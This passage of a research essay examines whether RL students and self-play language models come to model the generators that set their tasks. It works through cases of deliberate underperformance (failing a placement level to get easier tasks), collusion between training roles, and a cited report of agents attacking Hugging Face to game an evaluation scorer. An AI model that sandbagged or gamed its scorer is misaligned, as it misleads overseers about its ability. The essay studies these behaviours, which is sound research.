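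The idea comes from *off-belief learning*, a method for training agents that cooperate. Two card players might develop a convention in which discarding the leftmost card means "I hold an ace". Off-belief learning prevents this by training each player as if the other's earlier moves had followed a fixed rule, such as choosing at random. Jiang and colleagues describe SAMPLR as the same method, with the generator as the other player.

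Although they don't discuss such a case, a generator's choices could carry information in the same way. If a curriculum put ice mainly on winding roads, a student driver could learn to treat bends as a sign of ice. The student would then have learned what the generator tends to do, which would help in training but mislead it afterwards. SAMPLR would remove the reward for learning this, because it redraws the ice regardless of where the curriculum tends to put it.

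### Fruit and black ice

In the first experiment, a student had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct in each level, and nothing showed which. The reward was 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple was correct 70 per cent of the time, so always eating the apple would give an average reward of 2.1, and always eating the banana would give 3.

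Students trained on random levels reached an average return of only about 1, mainly because getting through the rooms was hard. Students trained with robust PLR, which stores and replays high-regret levels, did even worse. The apple becomes the better choice if it is correct in more than 10/13 of levels (about 77 per cent), so a slight shift in the proportion was enough to change the best policy. The curriculum swung back and forth because a student that prefers one fruit has the most regret on levels where the other is correct. With naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this task, the students learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the last room, and solved levels with more rooms.

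The swings in the curriculum depended on the student's own behaviour, so predicting them would have required a reactive model. A student that remembered previous levels might have learned one, but Jiang and colleagues did not look for it.

The second experiment used a car-racing game in which some stretches of track had invisible ice, where the car could neither brake nor accelerate. On average, about 6 per cent of the track was icy, but the proportion varied from track to track. SAMPLR's program counted the icy stretches the car had already crossed. If three of the first ten were icy, for example, it redrew the remaining stretches, giving each about a 15 per cent chance of ice. The table shows the students' returns on Formula One circuits they had not seen, averaged over ten training runs.

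| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20 per cent | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40 per cent | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60 per cent | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80 per cent | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's students did as well as those trained with naive grounding in the usual conditions and better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR's students did worst throughout. They met less ice in training than students trained on random tracks, although one might expect a curriculum that seeks out difficulty to show students too much ice and make them too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret.

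The driving network had no memory, so anything it had learned about the frequency of ice must have been in its weights. However, neither experiment isolates the effect of a distorted prior, because Robust PLR's drivers also had less practice on ice and its fruit eaters had to learn from a target that kept changing. A student could also behave as these did without storing a frequency, since a habit of eating apples, strengthened whenever eating them is rewarded, would have the same effect.

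### An adversary that pushed one robot harder

There is also some evidence of a generator learning about its students. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, describes a robotics trial of PAIRED by Dennis and colleagues. As in the mazes, the adversary's reward was the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. But here the adversary chose forces to apply to the robot while the student was controlling it, whereas in the mazes it finished each level before either student played.

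Training failed. The adversary appeared to tell the two students apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. Its reward then no longer measured regret. If the protagonist scores 10 under heavy pushing and the antagonist scores 90 with hardly any, the adversary's reward is 80, even if the two would have scored the same under equal forces. In Dennis and colleagues' published hopping-robot experiment, by contrast, PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

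The researchers did not establish how the adversary distinguished the students. The students may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state indicated which one was controlling it. If the robot leans forward 80 per cent of the time under the protagonist and 20 per cent under the antagonist, an adversary that pushes whenever the robot leans forward will push the protagonist four times as often. It could learn this rule by trial and error, without representing two students or what either is trying to do. The proposer that copied its seed theorems likewise earned its reward without needing information about its solver.

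Dharna and colleagues also speculate that the antagonist may have colluded by learning to return to states in which the adversary could identify it. That would be an example of a student adapting to its generator, but it wouldn't require an agent model. The antagonist would score better in states where the pushes were weak, so ordinary reinforcement learning would make it return to them.

### Language models with other sources of information

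*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current language models can reason explicitly about their own training when they have enough information about it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer of a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

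Neither finding shows that a model can learn about the source of its tasks from the tasks alone. The reasoning that Jang and colleagues describe depended on information about the training, and language models can also use what they have read about how developers train them. The agents in METR's investigation based some of their beliefs about the scorer on a research paper describing the benchmark, and some of those beliefs were wrong. A scorer also differs from a generator because it judges answers but does not choose the next task.

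### Grading the evidence

The grades below depend on what each finding can rule out. None of these studies tested whether a student could predict its generator's choices in new circumstances, a test needed to show that the student models the generator as an agent.

| Finding | Distribution model | Reactive model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained across many tasks (Mikulik and colleagues) | Strong, for small tasks with fixed frequencies | None; the tasks did not react | None |
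| Students of distorted curricula (Jiang and colleagues) | Moderate; other effects may have contributed | Not tested | Not tested |
| PAIRED's adversary in robotics (Dharna and colleagues) | None | Weak, and about the students; an anecdote without measurements | None; a simple rule could explain it |
| Collusion by PAIRED's antagonist (Dharna and colleagues) | None | Conjecture | None |
| Language models reasoning about training (Jang and colleagues) | None | None | Suggestive of a model of the training process, but not of one learned from tasks |
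| Agents investigating a scorer (METR) | None | None | Suggestive of a model of the scorer, but partly drawn from documents |

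## What does the precedent predict about students trained against an adversary?

None of the experiments on students tested whether a student models its generator as an agent, so the predictions here are inferred from experiments with other kinds of agent. Those experiments suggest that an ordinary learner comes to model other agents if it has memory, meets varied agents without knowing in advance which one it faces, and can get more reward by knowing about them or influencing them. How far a student meets these conditions depends on its training, so the table gives predictions for five set-ups.

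| Set-up | Predicted model of the generator | How it would show | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Distribution model, in the weights | Habits that suit common levels and persist when the frequencies change | Firm |
| Memory that resets at every level | Distribution model, used as a prior within each level | Good early guesses on familiar kinds of level; no effect of earlier levels | Firm if frequencies are stable, less so if the generator learns |
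| Trials of many levels, each trial from one of several generators | Several distribution models and an estimate of which one applies | Success that rises over the first levels of a trial | Fairly firm |
| The same, with generators that react within the trial | Reactive model | Behaviour that costs reward on one level and gains more on later ones | Moderate; weak for an agent model |
| Pretrained language model, perhaps sharing weights with its proposer | Distribution model from training, plus general knowledge of test-setters from text | Remarks about a task's author or purpose, without steering | Weak |

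### Students that start each level afresh

A student without memory, like those in Dennis and colleagues' hopping-robot experiment, can store what it learns about the task generator only in its weights. The prediction that such a student will model the distribution of tasks is firm because it follows mostly from the student's architecture.

The students in PAIRED's mazes did have memory, but it probably lasted only for one level. A student like this can use its distribution model as a prior and revise it as it explores. Theoretical work also supports this view. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training against a regret-maximising adversary can stall. Once the student has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary presents only levels on which regret can't fall further, even if the student could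 still improve on others. The paper's refined objective leads to policies that act consistently with a "Perfect Bayesian" policy over all levels, which, roughly, takes the best action given its beliefs about which level it is in. Those beliefs are about the level, not the generator's purpose. But the result describes the policy that training should reach and doesn't establish what a network represents.

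One objection to comparing generators with opponents is that a student sees levels but never sees the generator act. In PAIRED, the student sees only small patches of the finished maze. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a language model acting as proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, a formal version of it and code that solves it. When the same model acts as solver, it receives only the words.

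This objection is decisive for students that forget each level, because a level is in effect one move by the generator, and a single move can't show how the generator reacts. It is weaker for longer trials, where a student sees a series of moves and its own results in between. In work by Mon-Williams and colleagues, "blind" cooks never saw their partners, yet those trained with varied partners coped better with new ones.

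### A placement level

When would a student gain by influencing its generator? The following example is constructed and does not come from an experiment. A student solves easy levels 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 40 per cent of the time, and earns one point per solved level. A trial begins with one easy level that serves as a placement test. If the student solves it, the generator sets ten hard levels. If the student fails, the generator sets ten easy ones. The expected totals are:

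- **The student tries:** 0.9 × (1 + 10 × 0.4) + 0.1 × (0 + 10 × 0.9) = 5.4
- **The student fails on purpose:** 0 + 10 × 0.9 = 9

The student doesn't have to work this out. Even if it always tries, it fails one placement level in ten by accident, and it averages 9 points in those trials and 5 in the others. Reinforcement learning on each trial's total score would therefore make the student more likely to fail the placement level.

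The size of the advantage depends on how long the consequences last. Write V_f for the expected return from the remaining levels after a failure and V_s for the same after a success. A success is worth 1 + V_s and a failure V_f, so failing on purpose pays when

V_f − V_s > 1

Each easy level is worth half a point more than a hard one. A student that fails the placement level breaks even if two levels follow it and gains if three or more do.

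Now suppose that the generator decides again after every level, setting a hard level after each success and an easy one after each failure. A student that always tries passes 90 per cent of easy levels and fails 60 per cent of hard ones, so in the long run 40 per cent of its levels are easy. It averages 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 points per level. A student that fails every hard level on purpose gets easy levels about 53 per cent of the time, but it scores only on those and averages 0.47. For a student that always tries, facing an easy level next instead of a hard one adds only a third of a point in the long run, which is less than the point it would lose by deliberately failing a level it could have passed.

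Discounting also affects whether the student should fail the placement level on purpose. Suppose each level takes 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, the advantage of ten easy levels over ten hard ones shrinks from 5 points to about 0.76, so the student should try on the placement level. With a factor of 0.999, the advantage is about 3 points, so the student should fail. If training scores each level alone, as in most of the systems described so far, it doesn't reward purposeful failure under either generator.

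Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, provide terms for this difference. They study environments whose rewards and dynamics depend on the learner's policy. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it brings about. Under certain assumptions, repeated retraining converges to such a policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the *performatively optimal* policy, which earns the most after the environment has responded to it. In the placement example, always trying is stable and earns 5.4, while failing the placement level is optimal and earns 9.

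Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Tirole and Laffont (1988) model a principal, such as an employer, who revises an agent's incentives after seeing the agent's first results, which depend on ability and on effort the principal cannot observe. The *ratchet effect* occurs when workers hold back because they expect higher output to bring higher targets or lower pay. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour-market competition, and almost none with it. A student can't leave for another generator, so its position is closer to that of the workers without competition. However, the workers in those experiments foresee how firms will respond, whereas a student could learn to hold back by trial and error.

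Some real curricula also have something like a placement test. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trains agents to plan delivery shifts and measures their weaknesses with 16 fixed test tasks per skill. The results determine which skills later training emphasises. After 100 updates, agents trained on this adaptive curriculum earned 18 per cent more in evaluation than agents trained with uniform sampling, and 10 per cent more than agents whose curriculum stayed fixed to their initial weaknesses. This suggests that the tests detected real weaknesses. But failing a test here leads to more practice at that skill, so an agent rewarded for its total income would gain by failing tests of skills that it finds easy and lucrative.

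### Steering without a model

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would come to show the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. In the placement example, an incentive to fail is present no matter how training scores the student, but scoring each level separately should hide it.

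Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. The agent received no observations, and its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

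With ordinary policy-gradient learning, agents almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations with frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward function had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why selection can lead to cooperation. Selection can work on a longer timescale than the learning rule inside it. It can also act on a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago and is now collecting the benefit. To test the first explanation, they replaced the selection step with a policy-gradient algorithm that maximised the summed reward of the last few steps. Agents cooperated only if the sum covered more than one step.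 To test the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. The agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but this required a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, without which they always defected.

The same thing happened in a prediction task with two random targets, each zero on average. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting above 0.5 for one target removes the random variation in the other at the next step, making it easier to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error. Ordinary learners did not make such predictions, but learners in large populations often did.

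In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also caused larger shifts in who used the service and what interested them. At the same accuracy, it caused a larger shift than ordinary training only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Weaker learners apparently couldn't exploit the incentive to change users.

These results make it harder to infer that an agent models its environment just because it steers it. A policy that consists of one number and observes nothing has no room for such a model, yet agents with these policies gave up immediate reward to improve what they would face next. The pressure to do so came from the training process around them. A student that fails placement levels might likewise have no representation of its generator.

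They also suggest that even a student without memory could learn to steer its generator. If a laboratory trained many students, each with its own generator, and copied the ones with the highest training returns, it would favour students whose behaviour led their generators to set easier levels. The laboratory could avoid this by selecting on levels that the generator doesn't control. Dennis and colleagues did this when they used a separate set of validation mazes to choose the training settings for their tests on unfamiliar mazes.

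Krueger and colleagues propose another remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next one benefits. It brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to the level of ordinary learning, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It didn't work in the news service, and the researchers think this was because the copies had become too different for the same behaviour to suit them all. Rotating students among learned generators could run into the same problem, since each generator would have adapted to different students.

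### Interests that are not strictly opposed

An adversary that minimises the student's return loses exactly what the student gains. One that maximises regret does not, because on any level

return + regret = best achievable return

and the best achievable return varies between levels. In the game that Jiang and colleagues analyse, the student's payoff is its return and the generator's payoff is the regret. Both can therefore gain from a move to levels with a higher best return.

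Suppose that a generator is choosing between two kinds of maze, where longer routes earn less even for a perfect student:

| Maze | Best return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Short, with the student dawdling | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The generator first chooses long mazes, and the student earns 0.40. If the student solves short mazes slowly, its regret on them rises to 0.25 and the generator switches to them. The student then earns 0.70 and the generator 0.25, so both are better off. The designer is not, because the student spends its training on mazes it could already solve.

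Under PAIRED's original rule, the student receives the negative of the regret, so it would have no reason to dawdle: doing so would lower its reward from −0.20 to −0.25. But Dennis and colleagues found that their students learned to solve longer mazes when each maximised its own return, so a designer could have good reason to choose the reward that allows steering.

A student scored level by level could not keep dawdling even if dawdling earned return. It would do better on each short maze by hurrying, which would lower regret and send the generator back to long mazes. To benefit, the student has to keep its slower pace while the generator adjusts. That makes the student the leader in a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes curriculum design as such a game with the usual order,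 in which the teacher leads. It also points out that the order in adversarial training depends on the speed of learning. The protagonist leads if the adversary trains to convergence before each of the protagonist's updates, and the two move simultaneously if they update at the same rate. A generator that adapts much faster than its student therefore puts the student in the leader's position.

A learner can steer its partner even when their interests are strictly opposed. Shaper won steadily at matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because its partner learned naively. A far-sighted partner would have resisted. In the dawdling example, however, the generator's own reward rises, so looking further ahead would not by itself give the generator a reason to resist.

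### Trials that span many levels

In the third set-up, the student's memory and return cover many levels, and one of several generators supplies all the levels of a trial. Suppose one generator puts the exit of the forked maze on the left 70 per cent of the time and another puts it on the right 70 per cent of the time. A student that meets each generator in half its trials has at best a 50 per cent chance of success on the first level. If it then goes where the exit was on the first level, it succeeds on the second with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Over a long trial, it can learn which generator it faces and approach a 70 per cent success rate. This prediction is fairly firm because the networks that learned to predict coins of unknown bias solved the same problem.

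The student could also learn to detect a change of generator. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' adaptation experiment, the partner changed in half of the training episodes, at a random point in the middle part of the episode. A student trained without such changes would have less reason to keep checking for them.

A serious objection, however, is that most students face only one generator. Training can build that generator's behaviour into the student's weights, leaving nothing to infer during a trial. A generator that learns does change, but memory helps only if the generator changes faster than the student's weights can adapt or returns to earlier behaviour. Robust PLR has two sources of levels, but they don't supply the missing variety because the student learns only from the stored levels. An ordinary student is therefore less likely to represent its generator, though mixing several generators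 would remove the objection.

The fourth set-up adds generators that react within the trial. PAIRED's maze adversary could react only through a weight update, because its observations did not include the student's results. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024), the teacher observes the student's past returns, so its choices can change as soon as the student's results do. The generator in *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) earns reward when the student needs more than a threshold number of steps to reach a goal, and the threshold rises after a fixed number of successes. A student whose return spanned several threshold increases could gain by succeeding less often or more slowly.

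The precedent predicts that students trained against adversarial generators will form a reactive model of the generator and steer it when doing so increases their reward. The main support is that M-FOS and Shaper learned to influence their partners using only the total reward from a trial. But they did so in small games, usually with the same kind of partner in training and testing, so the prediction is only moderately firm.

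Even here, the student may not need to represent much. If one generator always begins with a recognisable placement level, the student only needs a habit of failing that level. Knowing about the generator is more useful when generators vary. Suppose half of them reverse the rule and reward a success with ten easy levels. With these, trying earns 0.9 × (1 + 9) + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, and failing on purpose earns 4. If the student can't tell the two kinds apart, it should always try, which averages 7.4 points. If it can, it should fail with the first kind and try with the second, which averages 9.2. The extra 1.8 points per trial give it a reason to look for signs of which kind it has, provided some appear before the placement level.

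The student in this example doesn't need an agent model, because two rules are enough, one for each kind of generator. As with the third arm of the maze, an agent model would become useful if the kinds of level kept changing, especially if many generators shared a few goals. ToMnet's embeddings are some evidence that networks can group agents by goal. But ToMnet learned by predicting agents whose moves it could see, while a student would have to learn to group generators from reward, so this prediction is weak.

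### Language models that solve their own problems

A language model in self-play usually has no memory from one task to the next. Pu and colleagues formalise the solver as maximising its expected reward over tasks drawn from the training pool, which leaves out any effect of its answers on later tasks. In *CompassPlay*, the proposer may receive past tasks in its prompt, but the solver receives only the current one. The solver should therefore learn a distribution model. For example, if the proposer favours problems that the solver often gets wrong, the solver's first answer will be wrong more often than usual, and it could learn to check that answer without representing why it is often wrong.

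What these students know before training starts sets them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six open models from four families to separate prompts used in evaluations from prompts used in deployment. For every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The models therefore carry some information about the kind of situation a prompt comes from. This information falls well short of a model of a proposer's goal, and the models did not acquire it by solving a proposer's tasks.

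Sharing weights could make it easier for a solver to model the proposer. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents that used their own policy to interpret others, and these agents had less of an advantage when the two roles differed. A model that both writes and solves problems has practised both roles. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* argues that each role improves the other through the shared weights, but it describes a transfer of skill at formulating problems. The solver is rewarded for its answer, and nothing in the training requires it to infer the proposer's aim.

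A very capable proposer might also give the solver little to react to. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several dominant strategies from which the solver learns nothing useful. If a strategy is best whatever the solver does, a reactive model of the proposer has nothing to represent. The paper also finds that the proposer's real goal is to hit a target success rate. If the reward is 1 minus the success rate, as is common, and is given only when some but not all of eight attempts succeed, the best target works out to about 26 per cent. A solver that failed on purpose would get easier problems, but only until it was again succeeding 26 per cent of the time, so hiding its ability would gain it nothing in the long run.

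With shared weights, one role might also give up reward to benefit the other. Whether this would raise their combined reward depends on how the rewards are defined. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, so the two rewards always add up to 1 and the model as a whole can't gain. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the proposer gets 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers match, and 0 otherwise. If the solver gives eight matching answers, its average reward is 1 and the proposer's is 0. If one answer deviates, the solver's average falls to 0.875 and the proposer's reward rises to 1. A deliberate mistake by the solver would therefore raise the combined reward, but the solver's reward for each answer doesn't include the proposer's. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but should stay hidden, unless something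 else in the training selects models by the combined reward of both roles.

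## How could one tell whether a student models its generator as an agent?

A student can do well against a hostile generator by following a rule. In the maze with two arms, each past level has four possible outcomes, because the student may have entered either arm and the exit may have been in either. Five levels allow 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, and a table with 1,024 entries can list the exit's next position after each. Such a table reproduces any generator whose choice depends only on those five levels, whatever its goal. A longer history only needs a longer table, so a good fit to past levels cannot show that a student represents a goal instead of a rule.

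Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes it in tests of whether an animal understands what others can see. An animal may simply expect others to approach food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. A new kind of barrier helps tell the two apart because no such rule covers it, but an animal could use its own experience of what the barrier hides to work out what someone else can see. As the title says, dogs did not do this.

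### Same goal, new means

The equivalent test for a student is to keep the generator's goal the same but change the means available to it, as when the maze designer was given a third arm of the maze to use.

Developmental psychologists use similar tests. According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, by about nine months, infants who see an animated ball jump over a barrier towards a second ball infer that its goal is to reach the second ball, because the jump is a sensible way past the obstacle. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts tests of this kind for machines and checks, for example, whether a program represents which object an agent prefers or only where that object is. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), each episode has eight trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by a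 test trial. If the agent has chosen a blue object over a red one in all eight, the program should rate a choice of the red one as implausible.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, explains why new circumstances are needed. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to infer, but a policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, so many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer who knows the agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments can recover the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise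 finds that an experimenter who can rearrange a maze may need only a few versions of it to recover the rewards.

Both results assume that the agent pursues its rewards competently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without this assumption, observing an agent, even in many environments, is not enough to determine what it wants. For example, a designer who wants the student to fail and always picks the best means behaves exactly like one who wants the student to succeed and always picks the worst means. This ambiguity matters less here because the experimenters set the generator's reward and so know its goal. A student could use either description, since both predict the same levels.

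### Two formal criteria

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises some function. It gives each description a prior probability of one half and uses Bayes' rule to work out which better predicts the system's behaviour.

In Orseau and colleagues' example, an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. Under the agent descriptions, the object heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. They accept that every physical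 system can be described in both ways. The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how probable each seems at the outset.

By this criterion, a generator is an agent if assuming that it aims to make the student fail predicts its levels better than simple rules do. Where the two predictions differ, student choices that fit the goal-based one would be evidence that the student models the generator as an agent.

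In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this criterion considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe looks as though it were optimising something. Also, when a system has very few possible behaviours, a goal explains little, because a rule can describe its behaviour just as briefly. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

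Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It slips on ice and moves the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70, so a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The same method can separate a goal from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means.

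A trained policy with frozen weights generally fails this test, because it cannot adapt when its actions have new effects. Kenton and colleagues count the policy together with its training process as the agent. A frozen generator would therefore fail, although the system that trains it would pass. The student would give evidence of modelling the generator as an agent if it expected different levels after learning that the generator's choices have different consequences, but before seeing any of those levels.

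Some researchers doubt that such criteria pick out an objective property. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures goal-directedness by how well a model that optimises a goal predicts a system's behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this general approach, arguing that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that almost any system can count as having a goal or not, depending on an arbitrary choice of reference point. If the two later papers are right, there may be no final answer to whether a generator is "really" an agent. Experimenters can still test whether a student predicts what a system trained towards a known goal will do when it has new means of reaching that goal, provided they fix the goals and the means in advance.

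### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It uses the forked maze and trials of 40 levels, across which the student keeps its memory and adds up its reward. On each level, the student can enter one arm, earning 1 if the exit is there, or skip the level and earn a certain 0.25. One of three kinds of source places the exits in a trial:

- **A hostile generator**, a learned system that earns reward when the student fails.
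- **A helpful generator**, a learned system that earns reward when the student succeeds.
- **A biased coin**, which puts the exit in one arm 70 per cent of the time.

The generators observe the student's earlier choices in the trial, so they can react from one level to the next. The experimenters train several generators of each kind, with different wall patterns that do not reveal their goals. The experimenters hold some generators out for testing and never tell the student which source it faces. With two arms, entering yields a higher average reward than skipping, whatever the source. A student that picks an arm at random finds the exit half the time, and it can do better when the source is a helpful generator or a coin.

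The student also gets practice levels, in which a random process places the exit where the student can see it. Some have a third arm that is too long for the student to reach its end in time. There the student learns how far it can go and to skip when the exit is out of reach.

One could train three groups of students with the same network, learning algorithm and number of levels, but with levels from different places. The first group trains with live generators, which respond to the student. The second trains on recordings of levels that the same generators made for other students. These recordings keep the order of the levels but do not respond to the student. The third gets the same kinds of level in the same proportions, but in random order. After training, the experimenters freeze every student's weights and test all three groups with the same live generators. If only the first group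 copes well, the others probably lacked experience of a generator that responds to them.

The experimenters train one set of probes on the student's memory to identify the particular generator, and another to identify the generator's goal. They test the goal probes on generators that were not used to train them. On familiar generators, a probe could predict the goal from the generator's identity, even if the student had only learned to recognise wall patterns.

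Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a *floor*, which is what simple visible inputs already predict, and a *ceiling*, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here the floor could be the accuracy achieved using only the wall pattern, the number of exits in each arm and the student's number of successes. The ceiling would be the accuracy achieved using every choice and exit in order. Suppose a probe of the student's memory distinguishes hostile generators from coins 85 per cent of the time, and the ceiling is 95 per cent. The probe covers three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 55 per cent, but only a third if the floor is 80 per cent.

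The ceiling matters because the three groups may behave differently and so reveal different amounts of information about a source. In one of Garg's experiments, a network estimated an effect from the results of several simulated studies. On a new kind of data, the share of the ceiling that a probe recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent, even though the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Without the ceiling, the lower score would look as though the network's representation had got worse. As a related check, *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe on the simple features alone with one that also receives the network's representation. Garg found that this measure roughly halved on the new data, so it also needs a ceiling.

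Sometimes the levels contain no evidence that the generator is an agent. If the student always picks an arm at random, a hostile generator gains nothing from choosing one arm over the other, so its levels may look just like those set by a fair coin.

One test is to replace the generator halfway through a trial without resetting the student's memory. In some trials the new generator has the opposite goal but a similar wall pattern, and in others it has the same goal but a different pattern. A student that represents the goal should change its behaviour only in the first case. Its training must also include some swaps. Orseau and colleagues show why with the example of an object that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer that allowed for only one goal found the path easier to explain as the work of a device, while one that allowed for a change of goal strongly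 favoured an agent.

The two-arm maze now gets a third arm, which is too long for the student to reach its end. The student has seen such arms during practice, but never in a maze built by one of the generators. A hostile generator will put the exit in the third arm, so the student should skip and take 0.25. A helpful generator will put it within reach, so the student should enter. The coin flip still places the exit in one of the first two arms. Even if the student expects the flip to place it in all three equally often, entering a short arm earns 1/3 on average, which is still better than the 0.25 from skipping.

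In another version, the hostile generator gets the same long arm, but a clock shows the student that it has enough time to reach the end of any one arm, so the long arm no longer guarantees failure. The student can earn 1/3 on average by choosing among the three arms at random, so it should enter. This version applies Kenton and colleagues' criterion directly, because the maze looks the same and only the effect of the generator's choice has changed.

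The generators need some training with the third arm before this test, since frozen ones would not have learned to use it. They can practise with any other students, because when the long arm is out of reach, placing the exit there is the hostile generator's best choice whatever the student does.

Only the first three-arm level of each trial counts, because after that the student can learn from the result. The experimenters should also compare hostile-generator and coin trials in which the student has had the same number of successes. Otherwise the student might skip simply because the trial has gone badly and the new arm looks difficult.

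**Altering the probed representation.** Just before the third arm appears, the experimenters shift the student's memory from "hostile" towards "helpful" along the direction that the probe has found. If the student then enters instead of skipping, it was probably using that information. Shifts of the same size in random directions should have little effect, and the altered student should still skip practice levels whose exits are visibly out of reach. The experimenters could also replace the whole memory with one from a trial with another generator. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar test for their cooks, in which an agent starts with the memory from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. But a whole memory also includes the record of past successes, so changing a single direction gives a clearer answer.

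The table shows what each kind of model predicts for students trained with live sources.

| Test | Distribution model | Reactive model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the recording and mixture groups | Little difference once the frequencies match | Better with familiar generators that react | Better, including with new generators that share a familiar goal |
| Probes, compared with the floor | Exit frequencies, but little about the goal | How exits depend on the student's choices; the goal only for familiar generators | The goal, even for new generators |
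| Swap to the opposite goal | Adjusts slowly as the counts change | Adjusts quickly if it knows the new generator's pattern of reaction | Adjusts quickly even if that pattern is new |
| Swap to a new generator with the same goal | No change if the frequencies stay the same | May need to learn a new pattern | Little change |
| Hostile generator, third arm out of reach | Enters an old arm | Enters an old arm | Skips on the first such level |
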